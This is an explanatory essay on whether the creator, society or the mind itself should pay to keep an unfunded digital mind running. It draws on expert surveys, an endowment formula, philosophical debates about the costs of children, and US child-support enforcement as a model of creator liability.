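# Who Pays to Keep a Digital Mind Running When Its Creator Left It Unfunded

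## Running costs, the endowment duty and what happens when it is breached

A digital mind is a mind run on computer hardware that merits moral consideration for its own sake, as a child or a dog does. It is an open question whether any exist or ever will. A digital mind would need hardware, power and maintenance for as long as it ran, and somebody would have to pay these running costs. Some writers propose that its creator, the person or organisation that causes it to exist, should have to set aside enough money by the time it starts existing to cover its running costs, counting the returns the money earns. That money is an endowment, the proposed obligation is the endowment duty, and a mind whose creator breaches the duty is an unendowed mind.

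No law yet imposes an endowment duty. We can only infer the consequences of a breach from cases in which people left other dependants without support: children, freed slaves, seafarers on abandoned ships, and chimpanzees that laboratories no longer wanted.

The philosopher Bradford Saad gives nearly the same definition of digital minds in *Ten arguments for digital minds governance*, and ties their claim to moral consideration to their mental capacities. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025), a survey of experts, used a narrower definition that covered only computer systems with a capacity for subjective experience and a capacity for welfare at least roughly equal to a typical human's. The survey, conducted in February and March 2025, had 67 respondents, mostly researchers on digital minds, AI researchers and policy specialists, philosophers and other academics, with a few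 professional forecasters. Their median estimate was 90% that such minds are possible in principle and 73% that someone will eventually create one. The median estimates for creation by a given date were 20% by 2030, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100.

The groups behind those medians disagreed considerably. For 2040, the median estimate was 50.5% among digital-minds researchers, 35% among philosophers and other academic specialists, and 15% among the seven forecasters. Caviola and Saad warn that they probably recruited too many people who already thought the subject important. If so, experts in general are more sceptical than the headline figures suggest. A one-in-five chance by 2030, estimated from such a sample, is weak grounds for a statute, but it is enough to justify working out who should pay.

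The respondents also predicted who would create digital minds, assuming the first is a machine-learning system built by 2040. Most expected companies to lead and production to concentrate in the United States and China, though some mentioned outsourced locations, the oceans and space. They disagreed about whether creators would make digital minds deliberately or as by-products of other work. Someone who creates one by accident will presumably have set aside no money for it. The number of digital minds could grow fast. The median forecast was that within five years of the first one, their combined welfare capacity would match that of a billion humans.

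### What upkeep consists of

Most advanced AI systems today run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once, which a creator can buy or rent. According to The New Indian Express' *NVIDIA GPU price rise pushes up AI infrastructure costs*, buying requires a large upfront payment, followed by bills for electricity, maintenance and upgrades. Renting avoids those bills but exposes the customer to price changes. An endowment has to cover the cost of buying or renting for a mind that may outlast many generations of hardware.

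How much hardware a mind needs depends on how fast it runs. *Time flies when robots rule the earth* (Grace, 2015) explains the economist Robin Hanson's reasoning about emulations, which are human minds copied onto computers. An emulation needs computing power to think and memory to hold the contents of its brain. Doubling its speed roughly doubles the computing power it needs but leaves the memory about the same. Its yearly cost is therefore roughly k·s + m, where s is its speed relative to a human's, k is the cost of computing at human speed and m is the cost of memory. Halving the speed nearly halves the bill when computing is by far the larger cost, but slowing down further saves almost nothing once memory dominates.

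Hanson therefore set the slowest worthwhile speed at the point where the two parts are about equal. He estimated this speed at between a hundred-trillionth and a millionth of human speed, with a middle estimate of a ten-billionth. A mind running at that middle speed since the beginning of the universe would have experienced about a year.

In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) think it likely that digital minds with humanlike abilities could think at least thousands of times faster than humans, given enough hardware. They expect the cost of running such a mind to rise nearly in proportion to its speed until the speed nears the limits of the technology. Over a wide range of speeds, then, a year of subjective time would cost about the same, and the speed would determine how much calendar time it took. If the law only required a creator to keep a mind running,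 the creator could comply by slowing it almost to a standstill, so an endowment duty would have to specify a speed.

Storage is cheaper still. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) recommend preserving enough information about the most advanced current AI systems to reconstruct them later, and suggest that spending on the order of 0.1% of the running budget on this may be reasonable. That figure is a proposed level of spending, not a measurement of what storage costs. A stored mind does not think or feel anything, but storing it postpones its running costs and keeps open the chance that someone will pay them later.

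Shulman and Bostrom give a reason to doubt that cheap hardware would solve the problem. If firms keep producing minds and machines until a mind's wage only just covers its cost, wages fall towards machine subsistence, and an older mind that earns less from the same hardware no longer covers its cost. Its owner can delete it and immediately load a copy of the newest edition. Employers have some reason to keep human workers, because a new one takes nine months to produce and many years to raise, but a digital replacement arrives fully formed. Many digital minds could therefore be psychologically mature and able to live for a very long time, yet have very short lives unless somebody subsidises them. Shulman and Bostrom add that if dying young is a great deprivation for a being that could have lived long, such minds have an especially strong claim to resources.

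Hanson's emulations face the same choice. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World* reports that, in his book, an emulation that can no longer earn its subsistence is erased unless it has investments that pay for retirement at a very slow and very cheap speed. Those investments are an endowment the emulation has saved for itself, whereas an unendowed mind that cannot earn has no savings of its own and no money from its creator.

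The cost of keeping an old mind on a machine includes what somebody else would pay to use the machine, and recent prices show how quickly that can change. The price of a one-year rental contract for Nvidia's H100 chip rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) by the research firm SemiAnalysis, although most of the industry had expected it to fall as newer chips arrived. By autumn 2026 even the six-year-old A100 cost more to rent than it had in January, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*, which relayed figures from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Rents on the newer B200 had risen by 120% over the same months, so moving to better hardware would not necessarily have avoided the increase. These prices come from a boom and may well reverse, but they show that computing can get more expensive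 for a year or more at a stretch, which a mind without reserves might not survive.

### The argument for paying in advance

Shulman and Bostrom arrive at the idea of a bond through a thought experiment about people. Suppose humans could pour garden debris into a biochemical reactor and have a baby every few minutes. Some would make enormous numbers of children they couldn't support, and if nobody stopped them they would soon bankrupt any welfare system. Shulman and Bostrom think human societies would respond by restricting the rate of reproduction. Before creating any children, prospective parents might have to post a bond large enough to meet the children's needs, or the state might issue permits under a quota.

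They tell the story about humans to test whether such a rule is fair. On the principles they favour, two beings with the same functionality and conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of and however they came to exist. A restriction aimed only at digital minds would then look like discrimination. But if people would accept the restriction for humans who could reproduce in this way, it may also be acceptable for digital minds that can copy themselves. The restriction seems even easier to justify when the creator is a company, since a firm that makes minds for profit has little claim to a parent's reproductive freedom.

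They give the bond half a sentence in their paper and don't specify how large it should be, who should hold it, or what should happen to a child whose parents never posted one.

In *Ten arguments for digital minds governance*, Saad defends the duty that a bond would secure. He argues that anyone who creates beings that matter for their own sake takes on responsibilities. Human parents must help meet their children's basic needs as well as avoid harming them, and the law may rightly force them to if they will not. Saad thinks developers of digital minds will likewise have duties of support, and that legal enforcement matters more for them than for parents, because evolution has not disposed them to care for what they make and they may not recognise that a system they have built merits moral consideration. He adds that a state can protect only so many minds, which are cheap to copy but may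 not be cheap to protect. Bostrom and Shulman also think that profit-oriented firms and states may lack parental sympathies when they create minds, and they want regulation to prevent the creation of minds that would not have adequately good lives.

The comparison with parents carries the argument only part of the way. Parents pay as they go, and no state asks them to deposit eighteen years of food and rent before a birth. Their duty also normally ends when the child can earn a living, whereas an obsolete digital mind may never earn one again. So Saad's argument supports a duty to provide, and a further step takes one from there to a duty to provide in advance and without an end date. What supports the further step is the speed of copying in the reactor story, together with the ease with which a creator could walk away. (Whether the creator should owe the whole cost, or share it with society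 or with the mind, is a separate dispute.)

Researchers interviewed 29 experts on the governance of digital minds between February and April 2026. Almost all opposed legislation for now, a few had mixed views and one supported legislation of some kind. Several of those with mixed views would accept narrow measures. Bostrom and Shulman themselves wrote that calling for government regulation would be premature given the state of knowledge. The interviews also covered bills in several US states that would deny AI systems legal personhood. All 27 experts who discussed the bills had concerns about them, some because a ban might prove premature and harm either AI welfare or human safety. Such a law would presumably also prevent a digital mind from owning its endowment or suing its creator, so a person or agency would have to do both on its behalf.

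Waiting rules out some remedies, though. Legislators can still create a tax-funded scheme for minds that already exist, but it is too late to require a bond for them.

### How large an endowment has to be

Let c be a mind's running cost in the first year, r the yearly return on the fund after inflation, and g the rate at which running costs fall each year, also after inflation. The first payment comes due in a year's time. To meet it, the creator needs c/(1+r) today. The second payment is smaller, c(1−g), and the money for it has two years to grow, so it takes c(1−g)/(1+r)² today. The whole series is

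c/(1+r) + c(1−g)/(1+r)² + c(1−g)²/(1+r)³ + …

Each term equals the one before it multiplied by (1−g)/(1+r). If that multiplier is less than one, which is to say if r+g is greater than zero, the series has a finite sum: the first term divided by one minus the multiplier. One minus the multiplier is (r+g)/(1+r), the factors of 1+r cancel, and the endowment comes to

c/(r+g).

Princeton University has charged its own researchers on much the same basis. Goldstein and Ratliff (2010), in *DataSpace*, described a research data service with the slogan "Pay Once, Store Forever". They put tape backup at $0.24 per gigabyte a year and assumed that the cost would fall by 10% a year. They counted no investment return, so r is zero, and backing up a gigabyte forever costs $0.24 divided by 0.10, or $2.40. Disk storage added $3.07, assuming Princeton would replace the disks every four years at prices falling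 20% a year. They rounded the total of $5.47 up to a single charge of $6 per gigabyte.

One of their principles could sum up the endowment duty: "The fate of the researcher is irrelevant to the fate of the data." The data stays in storage even if the researcher leaves Princeton or dies.

An example with invented figures shows what the formula implies for minds. A private individual starts 1,000 digital minds, each costing $2,000 a year to run. The creator has $2 million in assets and $60,000 a year in disposable earnings (pay after taxes and other compulsory deductions). At the March 2026 price, renting one H100 around the clock would cost about $20,600 a year, so $2,000 would rent roughly a tenth of a chip for each mind. Nobody knows whether that, or even a thousand chips, would be enough to run a digital mind.

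With r at 2% and constant costs, each mind needs $2,000 divided by 0.02, or $100,000. The fund earns $2,000 a year, pays it out and never shrinks. If costs fall by 10% a year, each mind needs $2,000 divided by 0.12, or about $16,700. That fund earns about $333 in its first year and pays out $2,000, which leaves $15,000, or 10% less than it started with. The balance and the mind's running costs both keep falling by 10% a year, so the fund never runs out.

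| Yearly change in running costs (r = 2%) | Endowment per mind | Endowment for 1,000 minds |
|---|---|---|
| Fall of 20% | $9,100 | $9.1 million |
| Fall of 10% | $16,700 | $16.7 million |
| Fall of 5% | $28,600 | $28.6 million |
| No change | $100,000 | $100 million |
| Rise of 1% | $200,000 | $200 million |
| Rise of 2% or more | No finite sum | No finite sum |

Whether the endowment is large enough depends almost entirely on g, the figure nobody can know in advance. If the creator deposits $16,700 for a mind, expecting costs to fall 10% a year, and they stay flat instead, the money runs out in the tenth year. If prices jump before the first payment by as much as H100 rents did between October 2025 and March 2026, and only then begin to fall 10% a year, the mind needs about $23,000 and the fund is short by more than a quarter.

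Rosenthal et al. (2012) observed in *The Economics of Long-Term Digital Storage* that paper survives neglect well, while digital data need continual care and "thus a continual flow of money". They asked what would happen if the thirty-year fall in storage prices slowed or stopped. The price of Princeton's own purchases had fallen by 16 to 17% a year, less than the 20% in its formula. Goldstein and Ratliff still called 20% conservative, because switching to newer kinds of disk would bring further savings. They wrote that Princeton could adjust the charge if the assumption turned out wrong, but this works only for files that researchers have yet to deposit. For files already in the store, the university has to find the difference, or later depositors have to pay more than their own files cost.

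The creator in the example has far less than the required sum on every row of the table. On the 10% assumption, the duty is $16.7 million and the assets are $2 million, which would endow 120 minds and leave the other 880 with nothing. If computing makes up nearly all of the cost, the $2 million could instead endow all 1,000 minds at about an eighth of their intended speed. If it were spent on running all of them at full speed, it would last one year. The $60,000 of earnings would keep 30 minds running at first-year prices.

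### Default, remedies and tests

A court can order this creator to pay $16.7 million, but the creator never had the money. The creator is what lawyers call judgment-proof, meaning they have too few reachable assets to pay what a court orders, and no penalty will produce the missing $14.7 million. Other creators will have the money and hide it, perhaps in a relative's name. Searches and threats may work against them because the money exists.

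When a creator dies, their earnings stop. Other creditors will also claim against the estate, and the heirs may have divided it before anyone notices the minds. A company can dissolve, and its shareholders do not ordinarily owe its debts, so a developer could place each batch of minds in a separate firm with hardly any assets and let the firm fail once the minds stopped earning. Caviola and Saad's respondents expected companies to be the main producers, so this could be the most common form of default. A rich creator who lives abroad may still not pay if the courts there will not enforce the order, and if the creator is unknown, there is nobody to serve it on.

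These cases differ from that of a creator who paid the full sum in good faith but whose fund ran out because rents rose. Whether that creator owes more would depend on how legislators worded the duty.

There are three kinds of remedy. Creator liability makes the creator pay after the breach, through lawsuits, seizure of assets, or garnishment, which takes a debt directly from the debtor's wages or accounts under legal authority. Bonds and insurance put a third party's promise or a deposit in place before the mind exists. A surety bond, for instance, pays out if the person bound by it fails in a duty. Public and pooled funds pay for the mind whatever the creator does, using either taxes or a levy on many parties that covers the defaults of some. Schemes often combine these remedies, since whoever pays first can have recourse, a right to recover the money from the party who owed it.

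A remedy should be judged partly by whether anyone can enforce it, and how quickly. Running the 1,000 minds costs about $5,500 a day. If nobody pays that during two years of litigation and the host switches the minds off in the second month, the eventual judgment would do little for them unless someone had kept them in storage.

A second test is what conduct the remedy encourages. A fund that rescues every unendowed mind encourages people to create more of them, because people tend to take less care when someone else will bear the cost (moral hazard). A full bond discourages this, and would have stopped the creator in the example at 120 minds. Whether that limit serves the rule's purpose or is an objection to it depends on whether the other 880 would have had lives worth living.

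The last test is who finally bears the cost, often someone other than the first payer. An insurer recovers its losses through premiums, and firms that pay a levy may raise their prices. The residual payer is whoever bears the cost left after every other source has paid. If no scheme exists and the creator has nothing, the residual payer is the mind itself, which is slowed down, put into storage or erased.

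## Whether the creator, society or the new mind should pay

Political philosophers have long argued about who should bear the cost of raising children, and their positions carry over to digital minds with some adjustment. Tomlin (2015), in *Should Kids Pay Their Own Way?*, illustrates the dispute with characters from *The Flintstones*. Fred and Wilma live next door to Barney and Betty. Neither couple has children, and everyone has a fair share of resources. Then Fred and Wilma decide to have a baby, Pebbles, and their expenses rise sharply while their income and free time shrink. The dispute is over whether they can ask Barney and Betty to help pay.

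The dispute is only over the cost of giving Pebbles what she needs for a minimally decent life. Tomlin assumes that somebody must pay and asks who must pay first. He starts from a fair distribution to set aside reasons for helping parents that would apply anyway, such as poverty.

### The case for the creator and the case for everyone

Philosophers including Eric Rakowski, Hillel Steiner and Peter Vallentyne think Fred and Wilma should pay, because they chose to have Pebbles and so created the duties to look after her. To show the appeal of this view, Tomlin imagines that the couple instead get a pet, Dino, and are responsible for his existence too because they arranged for his parents to mate. Few people would expect their neighbours, Barney and Betty, to help pay the vet. To the neighbours, a digital mind that somebody starts for fun or profit looks a lot like Dino.

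Olsaretti, in *Egalitarian Justice, Population Size and Parents' Responsibility for the Costs of Children*, quotes a numerical version of the argument from Steiner and Vallentyne. Two people have 30 units of resources each. If one of them uses up 20 units, he can't then demand half of the remaining 40, because his right was to an equal share at the start. Suppose he creates a new adult instead. Splitting the 60 units three ways would give everyone 20, so his neighbour would lose 10 units through a choice she had no part in. Steiner and Vallentyne think he can't demand that either. In Olsaretti's worked version of their view, the neighbour keeps her 30 units and the creator gives all 30 of his to the newcomer.

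Copying would make each share much smaller. If the creator started 1,000 digital minds and each had an equal claim, an equal split would leave everyone, including the neighbour, with about 0.06 units. The creator's own 30 units would provide a full share for only one of the minds.

On the other side, the philosopher Rolf George, the economist Nancy Folbre and Olsaretti herself argue that neighbours who contribute nothing towards raising children are free-riding, because those children grow up to do the work and pay the taxes that everyone relies on. This argument rests on the principle of fair play, which holds that people who gain from others' cooperative efforts should do their fair share. Critics answer that Barney and Betty never asked for the benefit. Magnusson (2018), in *Parental Justice and the Kids Pay View*, recalls Robert Nozick's example of someone who throws books through other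 people's windows for exercise and can't then charge the householders for them, however good the books are.

Olsaretti argues that because a universal pension system shares the benefits of children among everyone, parents or not, justice to parents may require everyone to share the costs too. She also points out that most of what people regard as their fair share did not exist before anyone had children, but comes from continuing cooperation, which would stop if nobody raised new people to take part. Non-parents who complain that a new child costs them something are often complaining only that children benefit them less than they might have, and they have no right to be better off through other people's parenting.

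Society has good reason to pay for children, because it cannot last without them. The case for paying for digital minds is much weaker, at least at first. People have managed without them so far, and a company that creates one will usually sell what it produces, so its customers will already have paid for the benefit they receive. The case would become stronger if governments taxed digital workers' earnings and spent the money on pensions. A state that had done so for years could hardly deny responsibility for the workers' upkeep once they were obsolete.

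Even someone who accepts the fair-play argument might owe little. Shields (2025), in *Children as Public Goods*, argues that non-parents must share only the cost of the cheapest way to produce the public benefit without violating anyone's rights. Otherwise parents could increase other people's bills by choosing to produce more of it. Support for children beyond the necessary number, or for children who will never contribute to the benefit, would need some other justification. Shields admits that an approach based on public benefits is in some ways unfair and even cruel. It would offer nothing to a digital mind that no longer produces anything useful, or to the surplus copies when somebody launches 900 and 100 would have been enough.

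Olsaretti objects mainly that making parents pay for everything would leave citizens with no duties of egalitarian justice towards one another. Each person would have a claim to a fair share only against their own parents. A childless person would owe future generations nothing and could use up natural resources without doing wrong. This is a serious objection to the strict view, but it doesn't apply to a milder view in which the creator pays for a mind's upkeep and everyone still owes the mind something as a fellow member of society. Vallentyne's own theory is roughly of this milder kind.

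### What creators owe the mind and what they owe everyone else

Vallentyne (2002), in *Equality and the Duties of Procreators*, argues that people who bring a being into existence take on two separate sets of duties, one to the offspring and one to other people. These duties depend on responsibility for the being's existence, not on a genetic link. On this view, fertility doctors may count as procreators, while a person cloned against their will owes the clone nothing special. Vallentyne thinks the issues are basically the same for any being with moral standing, including animals that people breed or create in a laboratory. He doesn't discuss computers, but his reasoning would seem to cover digital minds too. It would also suggest that if a thief copies a developer's digital mind and runs the copy, the thief rather than the developer owes the copy something.

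A creator's duty to its offspring is small. It only has to ensure that the offspring's initial life prospects are not negative, where zero is the value of a life exactly as good for the being as not existing. Initial life prospects are all the futures the being might have when it acquires moral standing, weighted by their probability. Suppose a mind has a 90% chance of a good life worth 10 and a 10% chance of a miserable one worth −50. Its prospects come to 9 − 5, or +4. If the chance of misery doubles to 20%, they come to 8 − 10, or −2, and the creator owes it compensation.

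Creators must also not take an unacceptable risk that the being will have negative prospects, though Vallentyne doesn't say how much risk is too much. If the risk was acceptable only because they would probably look after the being, they must provide enough of the care people could expect from them to keep the risk acceptable. And they must honour any commitments they made.

This gives an unfunded mind very little protection. If it runs happily for a month and then stops painlessly when the money runs out, it has had a life worth living, and its creator may owe it nothing more. The creator would owe more if they had promised to fund it, or if without funding it would probably have a long and wretched existence on a neglected server.

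Vallentyne sets the standard this low because he finds problems with the higher ones. If creators had to guarantee a decent life, people who could offer only a life slightly below that level would have a duty to the child not to create it, even though he thinks the child would be better off existing. If creators instead had to do the best they could, the children of rich parents would have more valuable rights than the children of poor ones, which an egalitarian can't easily accept. A digital mind's rights would likewise depend on whether a large company or a student had created it. The first argument assumes that existing can be better for someone than never existing, and Vallentyne acknowledges that many philosophers deny such comparisons make sense. That argument is also less convincing when the creator could easily have paid for a longer life and preferred not to.

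The low standard would not leave children destitute, because Vallentyne thinks everyone has a strong general duty to help those with poor prospects. This is where the creator's duties to other people come in. When somebody creates a being with below-average prospects, it has a claim on everyone else's help. They may have to give more than before. If there is a limit to how much anyone has to give, another person who needed help may lose it to the newcomer. Vallentyne argues that the creator must compensate people for both kinds of loss. (Creators must also compensate people whose rights their offspring violate, even when the offspring are adults. Rakowski had argued that parents should pay for damage done by their children while they are minors.)

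His reason is that otherwise anyone would be free to clone millions of people with lives barely worth living. Equality would then require everyone else to transfer resources to them until the whole population was poor. The story of the reactor that makes babies illustrates the same danger, and it led Shulman and Bostrom to suggest a bond.

Suppose the state takes over the 1,000 unendowed minds from the earlier example and pays their running costs. On Vallentyne's account, everyone owed the minds this help, and the creator owes the public for it. The minds therefore don't have to win a lawsuit, or even be capable of bringing one, before they get support. The government would try to recover the money from the creator in its own name, as Germany does when it has paid child maintenance in a parent's place. It could settle for ten cents on the dollar without reducing what it spends on the minds.

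The people who bear the loss may not be taxpayers, though. If the welfare budget is fixed and officials pay for the minds by closing a homeless shelter, the creator has disadvantaged the people who slept there, and a payment into the treasury won't necessarily reach them. A debt owed only to the public could also leave the minds unprotected. If the government decides not to support them, it has no loss to recover from the creator, and the minds may have no claim of their own. An endowment duty would therefore protect the minds better if creators owed it to them as well as to the public, though Vallentyne's theory doesn't require this.

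He thinks the state may in principle use force to make creators meet these obligations, but not when enforcing a being's rights would be against that being's interests. That could easily happen here, because a court that seized the creator's servers and sold them to pay the debt might switch off the minds whose upkeep was at issue.

Poor people would find it hardest to meet such obligations. Vallentyne replies that those who started with average prospects and became poor through their own choices have no special complaint, and that those who started with worse prospects have their own claims on grounds of equality. Many people will find this too harsh as a rule about having children. It is easier to accept for digital minds, since people can lead full lives without creating one, and keeping a single mind running costs much less than keeping a thousand running.

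### Sending the bill to the mind

Tomlin thinks the debate has overlooked Pebbles. She benefits from her upbringing more than anyone else does, so perhaps she should pay part of the cost once she grows up. Tomlin doesn't think her lack of consent rules this out. He imagines people trapped in a machine, as in *The Matrix*, that has taken away their ability to make decisions. Rescuers free them at great expense without being able to ask first. It seems reasonable to ask the freed people to help pay.

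He sets three conditions for charging someone who hasn't consented. The benefit must be essential to an acceptable life, the recipient must have been unable to consent, and waiting until they could must have been impossible or unreasonable. A hairdresser who gave the prisoners a trim could not bill them when they woke up. Food, care and schooling for a young child meet these conditions. Pebbles has a right to these things, but that doesn't mean they must be free, just as people have to contribute to national defence even though the state ought to provide it.

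Tomlin suggests that society as a whole, or parents as a group, should put up the money for raising children. The children would then belong to one scheme and could divide its costs fairly, rather than each being in debt to their own parents. He supposes that Fred and Wilma's daughter, Pebbles, has ailments that require constant visits to specialists, while Barney and Betty's son, Bam Bam, is much cheaper to raise. If each child repaid their own parents, Pebbles would begin adult life with a larger debt through no fault of her own. The same reasoning seems right for digital minds, because a mind doesn't choose a design that makes it ten times as expensive to run as another.

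Magnusson thinks the whole idea fails, and gives the example of Alan, a retired helicopter pilot who longs to be a hero. Alan sets off an avalanche that traps some hikers, flies them to safety and hands each an invoice. They needed the rescue, he couldn't ask them, and they would have frozen if he had waited. Yet they surely owe him nothing, since they needed a rescue only because of him. Magnusson doesn't think they would have to pay even if the experience left them happier and closer friends, though they might be grateful. Parents also create the need they then meet, usually because they want to raise a child.

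Tomlin anticipated part of this objection. He accepts that parents who harmed their children by creating them and owed them compensation might be unable to charge those children. But he thinks most people don't regard ordinary procreation as harmful. Magnusson replies that Alan has to pay because he exposed the hikers to a serious risk, whether or not they end up worse off. Parents expose a newborn to a serious risk too, since it will die if nobody looks after it. Magnusson thinks Alan might have to pay even if a stray firework had caused the avalanche by accident, although he would deserve more sympathy. If that is right, people who create digital minds as a by-product of other work may have to pay too.

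Magnusson's argument is the more convincing of the two when the creator is a company that starts a mind in order to sell its work, because such a company resembles Alan more closely than most parents do. But the argument protects a mind only from its creator's claims. A charity that takes in an abandoned mind did nothing to cause its need and is much like Tomlin's rescuers. If the charity can't get the money from the creator, it might fairly ask the mind for a contribution.

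Having the mind work off its running costs raises a further difficulty. Tomlin's conditions cover only help that can't wait for consent. A child takes years to become capable of consenting, but a digital mind that arrives fully formed might be able to discuss terms within seconds. From then on, whoever runs it would need its agreement. Bostrom and Shulman hold that if an AI can give informed consent, nobody should put it to work without that consent, but they don't think consent is always enough to protect it. Developers could engineer a mind to agree, or firms could copy an unusually compliant one until its copies make up most of the workforce. Even a mind that wasn't engineered to agree is in a poor position to bargain if the alternative is erasure.

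A digital mind's work may not pay enough anyway. If wages fall to the bare cost of running the mind, as Shulman and Bostrom warn and Hanson expects, it can cover its monthly running costs but can't repay earlier costs or save for when a newer model takes its job.

A better wage might not solve the problem. Suppose a mind costs $2,000 to run in its first year and earns $2,500, and both figures fall by 10% a year. If it saves the whole difference at a 2% return, it has about $2,100 when a newer model replaces it after five years. It would then need about $9,800 to keep running indefinitely. Its savings are little more than a fifth of that and would run out in less than two years. The creator can also push the wage down by making more copies, since they compete with the copies already at work. If it were entitled to bill its minds, it could make so many that none could afford to pay.

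Society could still ask a mind that earns a good living to pay its current costs, as working adults do. Tomlin himself expects the best arrangement to divide the costs of childhood between parents and children. But a creator has good reason to keep a profitable mind running, so a mind whose creator has stopped paying is the least likely to earn enough to support itself.

### When the creator doesn't pay

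Tomlin's argument is about primary duties, which fall on whoever should pay first. Other people, and the state in particular, may have secondary duties to step in if that person fails to pay. The creator's duty to pay therefore doesn't by itself excuse everyone else if the creator fails to. In one of Tomlin's examples, Bart knocks Lisa unconscious and has to pay for her medical care. If Bart ran away, Lisa would still need a doctor, and the hospital shouldn't wait for the police to catch him before treating her. Likewise, a digital mind whose creator left it unfunded still needs support and still has a claim to it.

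Olsaretti says that even philosophers who want parents to bear all the costs of children can hold that everyone has an obligation to the children to step in when the parents can't pay. They would regard this as a last resort and an injustice to non-parents, which society must accept to avoid a presumably greater injustice to the children. Shields treats parents who can't afford the costs as a separate question, and thinks people almost certainly have a duty to support parents who can't pay as a result of an unjust distribution of benefits and burdens. A creator who has the money and hides it is a different case, but the mind needs power just as urgently, and the state can at least pursue the creator for the money afterwards.

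According to Tomlin, the philosopher Ronald Dworkin briefly considered sharing such costs through hypothetical insurance, which children would take out against their parents being unable to provide for them. People would pay, for instance through taxes, for the cover they would want if they all faced the same risk. Tomlin interprets this as requiring parents to pay first, if they can, and children as a group to pay second.

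Under this idea, digital minds with endowments would support those without. If one mind in ten had no endowment and each needed $16,700, the other nine would have to contribute about $1,900 apiece. If half had none, each of the others would have to contribute its entire endowment. Matthew Clayton, another philosopher whom Tomlin cites, would instead divide the costs of raising children among parents, also by asking what insurance they would have bought. Creators would similarly cover one another's defaults. That seems fairer than charging the minds, since creators chose to take part and are more likely to have made money from it.

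Either version is harder to price for digital minds than for children. Knowing that somebody else would provide for their children rarely makes parents unable to do so themselves. But a company could take the insurance into account when deciding how many minds to start and how much to set aside for each, so the number of defaults would depend partly on how generous the cover was.

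## Child-support enforcement in the United States

Every US state has an agency that makes parents pay towards children they don't live with. This system is a working example of creator liability, since most of these parents owe money because they brought a dependant into existence, and officials pursue those who don't pay. Congress created the federal programme behind the agencies in 1975, mainly to recover welfare payments from absent parents. The programme handled 11.3 million cases and served 12 million children in fiscal 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Child Support Enforcement (CSE) Program* (2026).

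### Identifying the parent and setting the amount

An agency can't collect anything until it knows who the parent is. The law generally treats a married woman's husband as the father of her child. An unmarried father can sign an acknowledgment of paternity and has 60 days to withdraw it. After that, he can challenge it only in court and only for fraud, duress or a material mistake of fact (Congressional Research Service, *Child Support Enforcement*, 2026). If anyone contests paternity, everyone involved has to take a genetic test. Parents on cash welfare who refuse to cooperate without good cause lose at least a quarter of the family's benefit.

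Child-support agencies can use genetic tests to establish paternity, but a digital mind has no genes to test. The developer, a customer and a thief could all start minds from identical files, and the files might not show who started which mind. To identify the creator, an agency would depend on records made at the time, such as a cloud provider's bills. Creators could sign a register, as unmarried fathers sign an acknowledgment of paternity, but anyone who planned not to pay would be unlikely to sign.

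The next step is the order, which states how much the parent must pay, based on a state formula. As of 2020, 41 states combined both parents' incomes and assigned the absent parent a share of the cost, six considered only the absent parent's income, and three first set aside an amount for the parents to live on. Either parent can ask for a review every three years, or earlier if circumstances change substantially. But a court can't reduce a debt that has already built up, so a father who loses his job and waits six months to ask for a lower order still owes the full amount for those months.

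Child-support formulas depend heavily on what parents earn, whereas an endowment duty depends on what a mind costs to run. For the creator of one mind, the two amounts might be similar. For the creator of 1,000 minds, an order based on earnings would leave most of the cost unpaid, while an order for the full cost would create a debt that nobody expected the creator to repay.

### Taking the money

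Agencies collect most support through the employer of the parent who owes it. The employer deducts the support from each paycheck and generally has seven business days to send it to a single state office, which then has two business days to pay the family. The parent who owes support doesn't have to do anything, and can't easily stop the payments without leaving the job. These deductions brought in 70% of the $26.6 billion that the programme collected in fiscal 2025.

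Parents who owe child support can't avoid paying for long by changing jobs. Employers generally have 20 days to report each new employee's name, address and Social Security number to a state directory, and the state forwards the report to a national directory within three business days. Computers compare the Social Security numbers with those of parents who owe support, so an agency in Ohio can find a parent who has started work in Texas. Self-employed parents are harder to reach. Past administrations proposed making businesses report their independent contractors too, according to the Congressional Research Service's *PRWORA at 30* (2026), a review of the 1996 welfare reform law that created the national directory.

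Federal law lets an agency take up to 50% of a parent's disposable earnings for child support if the parent is supporting another spouse or child, and up to 60% if not, according to the website PolicyRisk. Each limit rises by five percentage points when the parent is at least twelve weeks behind. An ordinary creditor can garnish at most 25% of a person's disposable earnings.

Agencies have other tools for collecting money that doesn't come from an employer. A federal service matches parents who owe support with their accounts at multistate banks so that agencies can seize the money. Agencies can also intercept tax refunds, unemployment benefits, insurance settlements and lottery winnings. Federal tax refunds supplied 4% of collections in fiscal 2024, while automated seizures and other methods supplied 19%.

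Some sanctions don't collect money directly. States can suspend a parent's driving, professional, hunting or fishing licence. The federal government can refuse or revoke the passport of anyone who owes more than $2,500. For years it mostly acted only when people applied to renew their passports. In May 2026 it began revoking the passports of about 2,700 people who each owed $100,000 or more, as Ali (2026) reported in *US to revoke passports for thousands of parents who owe child support*. Officials then lowered the threshold in stages and scheduled a cut to $10,000 for 30 November, according to the Hindustan Times' *US to revoke passports of Americans owing more than $10,000*.

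The State Department credits the passport programme with about $657 million in payments since 1998, or roughly $23 million a year. That is less than a thousandth of what all enforcement tools together collected in fiscal 2025. The threat can still work on people who have money and want to travel. Hundreds of parents began to settle their debts after hearing of the 2026 plan.

As a last resort, a judge can jail a parent for contempt of court. This is meant for parents who can pay but won't. In *Turner v. Rogers* (2011), the Supreme Court reviewed the case of Michael Turner, a South Carolina father. A judge had jailed him for a year over a debt of about $5,700 without deciding whether he could pay it. Neither Turner nor the child's mother had a lawyer. The Court held that the Constitution doesn't automatically entitle a parent to a free lawyer when the other parent doesn't have one either.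 But the state must then provide other safeguards, such as telling the parent that ability to pay is a critical issue, collecting information about his finances and explicitly ruling on whether he can pay. Turner had received none of these, so his imprisonment violated his right to due process.

The creator in the earlier example never had most of the money, so jailing them would only end the earnings that were keeping some of the minds running.

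### Collections and debts

The programme cost $7.0 billion to run in fiscal 2025 and collected $4.01 for every dollar it spent. In fiscal 2024, the most recent year with a breakdown of debts, parents paid $20.2 billion of the $30.9 billion that fell due, or about 65%. They also owed $115.7 billion in overdue support. Agencies collected something in 63% of the cases with overdue support, according to Boyer (2025), in *FY 2024 Preliminary Data Report and Tables*, but parents paid off only $7.5 billion of this debt, or about 6%.

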